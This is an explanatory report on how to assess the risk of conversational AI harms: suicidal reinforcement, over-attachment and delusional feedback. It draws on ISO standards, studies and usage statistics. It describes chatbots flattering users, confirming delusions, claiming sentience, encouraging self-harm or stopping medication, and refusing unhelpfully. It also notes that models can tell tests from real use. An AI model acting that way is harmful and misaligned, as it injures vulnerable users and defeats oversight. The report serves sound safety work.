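# Risk assessment methods for harms from conversational AI systems

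## What a risk assessment of a chatbot does

A risk assessment of a chatbot is a structured judgement of how likely the product is to harm its users, how bad the harm would be, and whether the company should accept the risk or act to reduce it. A chatbot, or conversational AI system, is software that holds open-ended conversation with a user. The chatbots in this report run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to generate likely replies. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for a continuing personal or emotional relationship.

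Structured risk analysis entered product development after the Second World War, largely through aviation, aerospace and concern about nuclear power plants, according to Jos van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Medical device makers adopted it later, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first complete risk standard for them in 2000. Commercial chatbots have no standard as established. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, found that they lack independent risk assessment, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. Meanwhile, Pew surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that 64% of American teenagers and about half of adults use chatbots.

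An invented service, for example, has one million weekly users, both adults and teenagers. A user can open a general chat to ask about homework or a tax form, or pick a companion character with a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations. The same language model writes the replies in both. The company adjusts or replaces the model from time to time, and users get the change without installing anything. Many real products also mix these two uses, however they are marketed. JCOTS concluded that separating "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for company makes little sense for policy.

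### The basic terms

ISO has two definitions of risk. Its general guidelines for organisations, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's. A company could follow that definition and record a lawsuit as the risk, with a user's death as merely its cause. ISO's standard for medical devices, *Medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019), defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The second definition suits user safety better because the assessor counts the injury itself.

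Risk combines likelihood and impact. ISO does not specify how to combine the two. One way is to multiply them. Another is to use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority level to each pairing of a likelihood category and an impact category.

Likelihood is the chance of something happening. ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022), allows assessors to express it in words or numbers, based on measurement or opinion. This breadth leads to ambiguity in practice, because "harmful replies are rare" could refer to messages, conversations or people. Harmful replies that make up a small share of messages may still reach many users over a year. For medical devices, van Vroonhoven writes that probability can be stated per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population. A likelihood for the invented service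 needs to specify an event, a group and a period, such as the chance that a teenager who uses companion characters receives at least one reply approving of self-harm within a year. Impact, which many documents call severity, is how bad the harm is if it happens.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. One example is the language model's tendency to agree with whatever a user writes. JCOTS also names design that makes software seem human, features that prolong a conversation, and weak ways of ending one. A hazard can be present for years without hurting anybody. For example, when someone wants help with a cover letter, the worst an agreeable chatbot can do is edit it poorly.

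Whether an event harms someone depends partly on exposure, the extent to which the person is subject to that event. Someone who talks to a companion character for three hours every night is far more exposed than someone who asks for a recipe once a week. Harm also depends on vulnerability, the properties that make a person susceptible, which could include a recent bereavement, a history of psychosis or loneliness. Age may also matter, though JCOTS found limited scientific evidence about minors' use of chatbots and noted documented harm among both adults and minors.

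In a chatbot risk assessment, harm means injury to a person's health, safety, relationships or ability to function. This definition covers more kinds of harm to people than the medical standard does, since a user can lose a marriage or a job without developing a diagnosable illness. Most concern has focused on replies that strengthen a user's thoughts of suicide, attachment to the chatbot that crowds out the rest of a user's life, and repeated confirmation of a false belief.

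A mitigation is a measure meant to lower the likelihood or impact of a harm. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect their designers intended, and notes in its vocabulary that treating one risk can create another. For example, a service that ends any conversation in which a user mentions suicide removes the chance of a bad reply, but it also leaves a distressed person alone and may teach them to avoid the word next time.

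Inherent risk is the risk before mitigations, and residual risk is what remains after them, including any risk the assessor never identified. The term "inherent risk" is common in company risk registers, but ISO's vocabulary does not define it. The introduction to ISO 14971 uses "inherent" in nearly the opposite sense, for risk that remains even after a maker has reduced it.

Inherent risk is hard to estimate as well as to define. Van Vroonhoven discourages makers from estimating a theoretical risk without a control that is always part of the design. A language model's safety training is such a control, since no user of the invented service will ever use the model without it. A sensible inherent rating therefore covers the model with its safety training but excludes the controls the company adds around it, such as filters, age checks and crisis messages. Another assessor might include different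 controls, so two inherent ratings are comparable only if both assessors state which controls they included.

### The steps in ISO 31000

ISO 31000 gives guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO offers no certification against it, so a company can claim to follow it without passing any test. ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision. The standard is useful to a chatbot company because it sets out the order of work. In ISO's usage, "risk assessment" covers only identification, analysis and evaluation, while treatment and monitoring belong to the larger process of risk management.

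Before assessing any risks, the company sets the scope and criteria of the assessment. For the scope, it decides whether to cover the companion characters, the general chat or both. The criteria determine which risks it will consider acceptable, and can come from laws, standards or its own policy. The company sets them first because a team that writes its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always choose ones that the results meet.

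Identifying risks means finding and describing them, including their sources, causes and possible consequences. The team can draw on past data, theory, expert opinion and the needs of the people affected. Suppose a clinician advising the example service warns that a companion character might go along with a user who believes that his neighbours are spying on him. The team records the source (a model that tends to agree with users), the event (the character confirms the belief) and the possible consequences, from lost sleep to a confrontation with the neighbours.

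In the analysis step, the team studies how the risk works and how large it is. It would estimate how many users hold such beliefs and bring them to a character, how often the character confirms them, and what happens as a result. Many of these estimates will be guesses at first. ISO expects an organisation to take explicit account of the limits and uncertainties of its information, so the team should record which estimates are guesses.

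Evaluation compares the result with the criteria. For example, the company might have set a limit on the share of test conversations in which characters may affirm beliefs about persecution. If the share in the tests is above that limit, the risk is unacceptable and the team moves on to treatment.

A company can treat a risk in other ways besides adding a safeguard. It can stop the activity, for instance by withdrawing companion characters from teenagers. It can remove the source of the risk by retraining the model to question unsupported claims, or it can change the likelihood or the consequences. It can also knowingly accept the risk, or share it through contracts and insurance. The choice of definition also matters here, because insurance transfers the company's financial loss to the insurer without reducing the user's injury.

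Monitoring means continually checking whether performance differs from what was expected. For the service, this would involve sampling conversations, reading complaints and repeating the tests. Every step also involves communicating with the people affected, who here include parents and clinicians as well as users.

### The medical-device version

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is worth borrowing from even though a chatbot sold for conversation and company is not clearly a medical device. ISO notes that the process can be used for other products. The standard covers software and applies from a product's conception to its disposal. It requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO confirmed in 2025 that the standard remains current.

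The concept of a "hazardous situation", the step between hazard and harm, is especially useful for assessing chatbots. It means a circumstance in which a hazard reaches people, property or the environment. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when a lonely user reads a chatbot character agreeing that nobody would miss her. Harm occurs if she then cancels a planned visit to a friend and gets worse.

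Distinguishing between hazards, hazardous situations and harms prevents some common mistakes. As van Vroonhoven explains, one hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation can lead to harms of different severity, so the maker should assess them as separate risks. For example, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users creates one risk with a lonely user and another with a man who suspects his neighbours. Assessors should also rate milder harms as well as the worst outcome, because a milder harm may be so much more probable that it is the larger risk.

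Van Vroonhoven also gives an optional way to split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm once it has occurred. A company can learn a good deal about P1 from its own records and tests, but P2 depends on what happens in a user's life after the conversation ends.

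The medical standard is more demanding than ISO 31000 in other ways that bear on chatbots. It requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Using the general chat as a therapist is an example, since many users report turning to chatbots for emotional support. Makers must prefer safer design to protective measures, and protective measures to warnings. They must also weigh all the residual risks together against the product's benefits, because several small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

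### The harm chain

For a chatbot, the path from hazard to harm is easier to study in four links:

1. **A vulnerable user.** Someone whose condition or circumstances make them susceptible uses the service.
2. **A risky exchange.** That person's conversation reaches a subject on which the wrong reply could hurt them.
3. **A bad reply.** The chatbot answers in a way that adds to the danger.
4. **An injury.** The person's health, safety, relationships or ability to function suffers as a result.

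In one hypothetical case, a sixteen-year-old with depression is using the invented service late at night and tells a companion character that she is a burden to her family. The character, which tends to agree, replies that it understands why she feels they would be better off without her. She decides not to wake her mother, and her condition worsens. In the medical standard's terms, the first three links together produce the hazardous situation, so P1 covers them and P2 covers the fourth.

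The likelihood at each link covers only the cases that passed the previous link. The likelihood of a bad reply is therefore the share of risky exchanges that receive one. This may be far higher than the share of all messages that do, because most messages are about ordinary matters such as homework and tax forms. Breaking any link stops the chain. An age check acts on the first link, better training on the third, and a prompt that brings the mother into the room on the fourth.

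The "as a result" in the fourth link is hard to establish because a vulnerable user is already at some risk and might come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. The assessor needs to know how much harm the reply added, which hardly anyone can measure yet. JCOTS found growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional and relational harm, but little evidence that particular design features generally cause such harm across a population.

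### Where chatbots strain the method

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, half of which the user has written, whereas an infusion pump should deliver the same dose whoever the patient is. If a man returns to the same suspicion forty times, those messages shape the model's next answer. JCOTS notes that the output is also probabilistic and that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. The probability of a bad reply therefore depends partly on who the user is. If the most vulnerable users also push hardest towards a bad reply, a failure rate averaged over ordinary users will understate the danger to them.

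This also makes it harder to define the product being assessed. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (International Medical Device Regulators Forum, 2025) treats two identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. By that logic, the general chat and the companion characters need separate assessments, even though one model serves both. JCOTS's refusal to separate companions from other chatbots seems to imply a single assessment. The two positions are compatible if the assessor groups users by what they do with the service, not by which feature they use. A user who confides in the general chat every night would then be grouped with the companion users.

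Many assessments of a device focus on an event, such as a shock or a wrong dose. The documented chatbot cases that worry JCOTS most involve sustained use, and some may contain no single reply that a reviewer would mark as bad. One warm message from a character is harmless, but several hundred may cause harm over weeks in which the user stops answering friends. ISO recognises that consequences can escalate through cumulative effects, but an assessor who scores replies one by one will not see the accumulation. The chain can also loop, because a user whom one reply leaves more isolated or more convinced is more vulnerable in the next conversation. To assess such harms, the assessor has to examine weeks of use as a whole.

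Finally, the product can change quickly. If the company replaces the model on its servers, a million people may be talking to different software within days, and earlier test results will no longer describe the product. The new model might respond better to talk of suicide but flatter users more. IMDRF advises makers of medical software to review their account of its risks with every update, and this advice applies easily to chatbots. A company can repeat its tests before each release, but such tests have become less dependable. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that general-purpose AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Their concern is with the most capable models in general, not companion characters in particular. Still, a company whose model behaves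 differently under test will learn how it treats users only by monitoring it after release, when people are already using it.

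## Three harms defined so that they can be rated

Reinforcement of suicidal ideation, emotional over-attachment and delusional feedback are all treated as harms in discussions of chatbots, but they are different kinds of thing. Reinforcement is something a chatbot does, over-attachment is a condition of the user, and delusional feedback is an exchange between the two. Only the term "over-attachment" implies an injury. An assessor who rated the likelihood of each without defining them further would be comparing how often a chatbot sends a certain reply with how often a person gets into a certain state.

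A taxonomy developed largely at Microsoft helps to separate these things. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems about times when a chatbot had affected them badly. They sorted the answers into 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 user contexts, then checked the result in workshops with seven people who had similar experience. The behaviours include excessive agreement, harmful suggestions and refusal to help. The impacts include emotional attachment, social withdrawal and reinforcement of false beliefs, and the contexts range from past trauma to the reason for opening the chatbot. In the harm chain, contexts describe the vulnerable user and the risky exchange, behaviours describe the bad reply, and impacts describe the injury.

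One behaviour can lead to several impacts. In two stories assembled from survey answers, a chatbot gives blunt, harmful advice to John, who is restless but coping, and to Leah, who is struggling with her body image. John stops trusting the chatbot, while Leah comes to physical harm. Different behaviours can also lead to the same impact. When Jane, who is recovering from alcohol dependence, asks for help with cravings, the chatbot only suggests calling a hotline. Raj, who has schizophrenia, gets replies that push him to doubt his own senses. Both feel that the chatbot has denied who they are.

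Because the researchers recruited people who had already had a bad experience, the taxonomy cannot show how common any impact is, but assessors can use it as a checklist. A definition used for rating should describe the chatbot's behaviour and the user's injury separately and specify which users it covers.

### Reinforcement of suicidal ideation

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. A chatbot reinforces it when its replies strengthen, approve or assist those thoughts. The injury is self-harm, death or a worsening of the thoughts. The behaviours include agreeing that other people would be better off without the user, describing death as a relief, giving practical help and discouraging the user from telling anyone. Chandra and colleagues found that milder, less obvious effects, such as unchecked rumination or validation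 of negative thoughts, could escalate into thoughts of self-harm.

The sixteen-year-old who tells a companion character that she is a burden illustrates the likely mechanism. When the character agrees, she reads the reply as the opinion of someone who knows her well. Her next message is bleaker, and the character's next reply builds on it. During the hours she spends talking to the character, nobody else learns how she feels.

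Each step is plausible, but the last one, from reply to injury, lacks direct evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found that most empirical work on mental health support had tested chatbots' answers to written scenarios. Researchers had not yet studied whether bad answers harm users' mental health.

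Raters need to distinguish reinforcement from harmless conversation about suicide. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) classify messages using separate codes for replies that acknowledge the pain behind thoughts of self-harm and replies that provide methods, instructions or encouragement. They cite clinical research in which talking about suicidal thoughts helped patients, but warn that indulging in fantasies about suicide may make matters worse. A company that counted every conversation about suicide as a failure would push its chatbot towards refusal, which can also hurt people. One person in the Microsoft survey asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when it declined without a proper explanation.

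Some replies can be read as either acknowledgement or reinforcement. Suppose a user tells a companion character that she is tired of being alive, and the character answers that anyone who had carried so much would want it to be over. "It" could mean the pain or her life. The reply is an acknowledgement if it treats her exhaustion as reasonable, and reinforcement if it treats dying as reasonable. A user who already wants to die will probably take this wording as agreement, so the assessor should count it as reinforcement unless the character makes its meaning clear at once, for example by asking whether she is safe. Reviewers need to see the surrounding messages to make that judgement.

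### Emotional over-attachment

Emotional over-attachment, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, obligations or wellbeing. A user must show both the attachment and the displacement to meet the definition. Chatbots encourage attachment through what *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls companionship-reinforcing behaviours, such as flattery, human-like design, replies that deepen the user's isolation and attempts to prolong the conversation after the user has got what they came for.

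The process often seems to start when a lonely or anxious user turns to the chatbot for relief. He attributes feelings to it and forms a bond. The chatbot never rejects him and has no needs he must accommodate, so it is easier company than people. He sees people less, which leaves him lonelier and gives him more reason to return. In the research Diel and colleagues reviewed, the later signs include social withdrawal, neglected responsibilities, craving, and relapse after attempts to stop.

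Researchers disagree about how much of this the chatbot causes. In a study summarised by Diel and colleagues, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that dependence is partly a symptom of existing distress, so an assessor who attributed every dependent user's troubles to the chatbot would overstate the risk.

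Enjoying a chatbot's company differs from emotional dependence, and Diel and colleagues note that bonds with chatbots can benefit users. The available questionnaires are poor at distinguishing the two. Many adapt scales for smartphone or social media addiction, none has clinical validation for this purpose, and some mix emotional dependence with reliance on a chatbot for schoolwork. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own questionnaire to 1,000 users, it classified 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. Because most users cross that threshold, it is unlikely to identify an injury.

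Time spent is not a reliable measure of over-attachment either. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, distinguish intensive use from compulsive use. Intensive use fills most waking hours, or involves repeated sessions that last at least eight hours or run overnight. Compulsive use requires impaired control and either putting the chatbot ahead of other activities or continuing despite recognised harm. Compulsive use is closer to over-attachment, but a person can use a chatbot compulsively without any affection for it.

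A widow with few friends might talk to a companion character for three hours every evening and grieve if the company withdrew it. Her grief would show strong attachment, which is only one of the two conditions. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, users whom Banks and colleagues interviewed compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Such grief is a separate harm, caused by the company's decision to withdraw the product. To establish displacement, the assessor has to know what else has changed in the widow's life. She is enjoying company if she still visits her sister and sleeps normally, but she meets the definition if she starts turning down her sister's invitations so that she can stay home with the character. The character may also relieve just enough of her loneliness to stop her looking for new friends. The assessor can't find records of friendships she never formed, so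 this effect should be noted as unknown, not as an absence of harm.

### Delusional feedback

Delusional feedback is a repeated exchange in which a chatbot confirms and elaborates a user's false belief. The injuries that can follow include fear, lost sleep, a broken marriage, a lost job and a psychotic episode. The American diagnostic manual, which Moore and colleagues quote, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." But the belief in delusional feedback need not be fixed when the exchange begins. Assessors who waited until it was fixed would miss the period in which a better reply might have helped.

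Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, propose a "delusional feedback loop" with four components:

1. **Vulnerability.** The user has a psychiatric history, uses drugs or is under psychological stress.
2. **Exposure.** The user talks to a chatbot whose replies are confident and fit what the user has written.
3. **Validation.** The chatbot affirms a distorted belief.
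4. **Reinforcement.** Repetition strengthens the belief and weakens the user's ability to test it against reality.

Dohnány and colleagues had already proposed a similar account, named after *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Their version explains more about the chatbot's part. Developers train models partly on human ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that support what they already believe, so models learn to validate users' beliefs. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues of excluding him, and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. He gives this agreement extra weight because it seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider. He then writes with more certainty, which gives the model more suspicious text to continue, so it in effect repeats his own interpretation to him in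 a stronger form.

The two accounts differ on who is at risk. Abesadze and colleagues make vulnerability a component of the loop. Dohnány and colleagues expect vulnerable people to face the greatest danger, but think the same amplification probably affects the wider population in subtler ways. This difference affects a likelihood rating, because an assessor who counted only users with a diagnosis would miss anyone whose first episode began during the conversations.

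Both accounts are hypotheses and are presented as such. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of theirs speculative. They support it with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a language model played the user and another the chatbot. Suspicion on each side predicted suspicion on the other, but no human took part. The 35 "cases" in the review by Abesadze and colleagues are publications, many of them reviews or commentaries. They include the *folie à deux* paper and the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, so the review adds little independent support to either. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles specifically on chatbots and psychosis, six of them conceptual.

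Individual case reports are consistent with the loop but also with other explanations. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report by Pierre and colleagues about a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative. A chatbot had told her that she was not crazy, but she had also gone about two nights without sleep and used stimulants, either of which could have contributed to her psychosis.

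Fiction and speculation can resemble delusional messages but are harmless. Moore and colleagues coded a message as delusional only if the idea was impossible or extremely implausible and the writer seemed to believe it. They excluded stories, jokes and hypotheticals, as well as widely held beliefs such as astrology and common religions. Even with these rules, they needed many rounds of revision before their software could separate role-play from sincere statements reasonably well.

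Users can also come to believe the fiction they write with a chatbot. One participant in the study started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Suppose a user of the invented service spends several weeks writing a ghost story with a companion character. One night she asks whether the character remembers her from another life, and it says yes. That answer could be a line in the story, or it could confirm a delusion. The best test is for the chatbot to break character, if the service allows it, and tell her plainly that it has no such memory. If she laughs and carries on writing, the exchange was fiction, but if she insists that the memory is real or has begun to make decisions because of it, further answers of this kind would be delusional feedback.

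An assessor also has to decide what counts as false. The man who suspects his neighbours of spying could be right, and neither the chatbot nor the reviewer can check. It makes more sense to ask whether the chatbot had grounds for confirming his suspicion, which it did not if it had only his own account.

### Evidence from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues based their codebook on chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families reported it. The logs came through an online survey and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team developed 28 codes and had another language model apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 labels, that model matched the majority human judgement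 78% of the time.

On average across participants, 65% of a chatbot's messages praised or affirmed the user, 29% endorsed a delusional idea and 21% implied or claimed that the chatbot was sentient. Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may become romantic.

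The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. The study also reports that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The software applied this last code correctly in only three of the ten flagged messages that the researchers checked, so the figure gives assessors a reason to look for such replies but is too weak to use as a failure rate.

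Self-selection also limits the study. Delusions appear in all 19 because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. They had no comparison group, so the logs can't show whether 65% affirmation is unusual. The study also can't show how many users come to harm, or whether the chatbot caused it. It does provide the actual text of long conversations that went wrong, while most other research relies on memory or invented scenarios.

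In a paper from September 2026, Morrin and colleagues studied a larger group in less detail. They analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 were first-hand, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account. They found delusions in 102 accounts, 50 of which described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and Morrin and colleagues think this might reflect flattery by the chatbot.

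| Reported feature or outcome | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) | All accounts (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 46 (48%) | 56 (62%) | 102 (55%) |
| Social isolation | 29 (31%) | 76 (84%) | 105 (57%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 18 (19%) | 43 (48%) | 61 (33%) |
| Hospital admission | 19 (20%) | 20 (22%) | 39 (21%) |
| Job loss | 13 (14%) | 18 (20%) | 31 (17%) |
| Financial loss | 6 (6%) | 11 (12%) | 17 (9%) |
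| Suicidal ideation | 7 (7%) | 4 (4%) | 11 (6%) |

Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. Eight of the 185 people had reportedly recovered, although many accounts did not mention recovery.

Relatives and friends reported isolation far more often than users did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise what is happening to them, or that families report the more severe cases. If the first explanation is right, a company that relies on users' complaints will miss many of the people it most needs to find.

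Like the chat logs, these accounts cannot show how common the harms are, because only people who believed that a chatbot had caused harm had a reason to submit one. The researchers could not verify diagnoses or establish causes. ChatGPT appeared in 68% of accounts, which may reflect its popularity. Most of the harms with a given date began in mid-2025, soon after an update that OpenAI admitted had made GPT-4o too flattering, but chatbot use was also growing at the time. Even the presence of a delusion was hard to judge from a short account, and the raters agreed on it only moderately. Both studies recruited through the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

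### When the harms overlap

One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that AI was sentient, declared love for the chatbot and felt watched. The participant died by suicide while messaging it. The conversations contained delusional beliefs, intense attachment and suicidal thoughts. An assessor who rated the three harms separately and entered this death under each would count it three times.

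The harms also worsen each other. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas about a 19-year-old man with psychosis who treated a chatbot as his main confidant. It agreed with his fear that medicines were poison and encouraged him to stop taking his own, so his treatment appeared to be failing. His attachment to the chatbot made him take its opinion seriously, and his isolation left fewer people to contradict it. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

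A calculation with invented figures shows the size of the error that overlap can cause. Suppose that in one year, hospitals admit 40 users of the example service after reinforcement of suicidal ideation, 50 after over-attachment and 40 after delusional feedback. Adding these gives 130. But 15 people had both suicidal reinforcement and over-attachment, 10 had both suicidal reinforcement and delusional feedback, and 20 had both over-attachment and delusional feedback. Each of those groups includes the same five people who had all three. The number of people admitted is therefore:

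40 + 50 + 40 − 15 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 90

The separate ratings would overstate the number of people admitted by 40, or 44%.

The company can avoid this by recording each injury once and listing every harm that contributed to it. It should still analyse the three harms separately, since they involve different behaviours and may need different safeguards. When it estimates what those safeguards achieve, it should count each prevented injury once. For example, if better handling of false beliefs and better handling of suicidal talk would each have kept the same man out of hospital, that is one prevented admission.

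## Likelihood from usage data and case reports

With the harms defined, an assessor can begin to estimate how likely each one is. People use the word "likelihood" for at least five quantities here. For reinforcement of suicidal ideation, they are:

1. the share of users who show signs of suicidal thinking in a given week
2. the share of messages that contain such signs
3. the chance that the chatbot gives one of these users a bad reply
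4. the chance that a user who gets a bad reply comes to harm
5. the part of that chance that the chatbot added to what would have happened anyway

The share of users who show signs of a risk can differ greatly from the share of messages that do, even on the same service. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each in a week, and two of them each write five messages about suicide. Those two people are 0.2% of users, but their messages about suicide are only 0.02% of all messages. A company could truthfully publish either figure, and neither depends on how the chatbot replied.

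### Expected injuries

The harm chain connects these quantities. The expected number of injuries over a stated period is:

Expected injuries = N × v × r × b × i

N is the number of people who use the service in that period, v is the share of them who are vulnerable, and r is the share of vulnerable users who get into a risky exchange. The term b is the share of those exposed users who receive a bad reply, and i is the share of users receiving a bad reply who then come to harm. In van Vroonhoven's notation, v × r × b is P1 and i is P2. For over-attachment and delusional feedback, b has to cover a series of replies over weeks.

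Some of these people would have come to harm without the chatbot. If i₀ is the share who would have done so, then:

Extra injuries = N × v × r × b × (i − i₀)

This counts only the harm caused by bad replies. Good replies might prevent harm, so a service could in principle prevent more injuries than it causes.

| Term | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| N, users | Companies count them |
| v × r, vulnerable users in a risky exchange | OpenAI has published weekly estimates for ChatGPT that cover both terms together |
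| b, bad replies to those users | Tests give rates for chosen scenarios; OpenAI has published relative changes in real traffic, without the underlying rate |
| i, injury after a bad reply | No measurement |
| i₀, injury without the chatbot | No measurement for these users |

The gaps at the end of the chain can change the estimate 500-fold. Suppose 1,500 users a week write about suicidal plans. If b is 1% and bad replies raise the chance of injury by 0.1 percentage points, they cause 0.015 extra injuries a week, or fewer than one a year. If b is 10% and the increase is 5 percentage points, they cause 7.5 a week, or 390 a year. Both pairs of values are invented, but no published evidence rules out either, so an assessor who gives a single number is choosing a point within that range.

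### What companies have counted

Anthropic has studied how often conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could distort users' beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The study found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations. That grade covers both replies that confirm delusional beliefs and replies that give fabricated information, so it could include invented facts given to a user with no delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

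The 0.076% depends on both the user's state and the chatbot's reply, so it roughly combines v, r and b for delusional feedback. But it is a share of conversations, not of users. If each user of the invented service held five conversations a week, the same rate would give 3,800 such conversations a week, which could involve 3,800 people or a few hundred who come back every day.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Dividing this by the 0.076% of conversations with severe potential would not give the share of severe cases that led to actual distortion, because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. They think 0.048% is probably too low, since someone who acts on a false belief may never return to the conversation to mention it.

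The measure of grading accuracy was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" as a success, and the severe rate depends on the boundary between those two levels. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The study also found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Few people use a companion service for software development, so Claude's average would probably understate the rate for such a service. The potential for distortion also rose with the user's vulnerability, so an average over all users would understate b.

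OpenAI's estimates are older but count users, which suits a risk assessment better. OpenAI published them on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), also from OpenAI, put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new estimates of distress. In November 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with serious mental health problems who turn to chatbots for support, still relied on the 2025 figure for suicidal planning.

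| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly ChatGPT users | Share of messages | Users a week at the invented service, at ChatGPT's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,500 |
| Potentially heightened attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,500 |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. The last column adds up to 3,700 people, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the true total could be anywhere from 1,500 to 3,700.

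To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, which it calls taxonomies, and reviewed them with outside clinicians. It then looked for those signs in real traffic. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable. When an event is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot.

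None of the three estimates measures a harm as an assessor needs to define it. They describe the user, so they cover v × r but leave out the chatbot's reply. A user can show "heightened attachment" without it displacing anything in their life, or disclose a suicidal plan and receive an excellent answer. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the 0.07% estimate for psychosis cannot distinguish a psychotic illness from delusions associated with chatbot use. At 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

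A weekly share also doesn't show how many different users are involved over a year. If 1,500 users of the invented service wrote about suicidal plans each week, the yearly total could range from 1,500, if they were the same users every week, to 78,000, if they were different users every week. The company could narrow this range by counting distinct accounts over a year, but OpenAI has not published such a count.

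ChatGPT's rates may not apply to a companion service. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. People who choose a companion character are more likely to want to talk about their lives, and the character's memory and personality encourage them to. The figures of 700, 1,500 and 1,500 are therefore placeholders until the company measures the rates among its own users.

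Other usage figures describe exposure but don't show whether it causes harm. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about the typical teenager but doesn't show how long the heaviest users spend. If 200,000 of the invented service's users were teenagers with the same habits, just under 4,000 of them could be having sessions of more than three hours.

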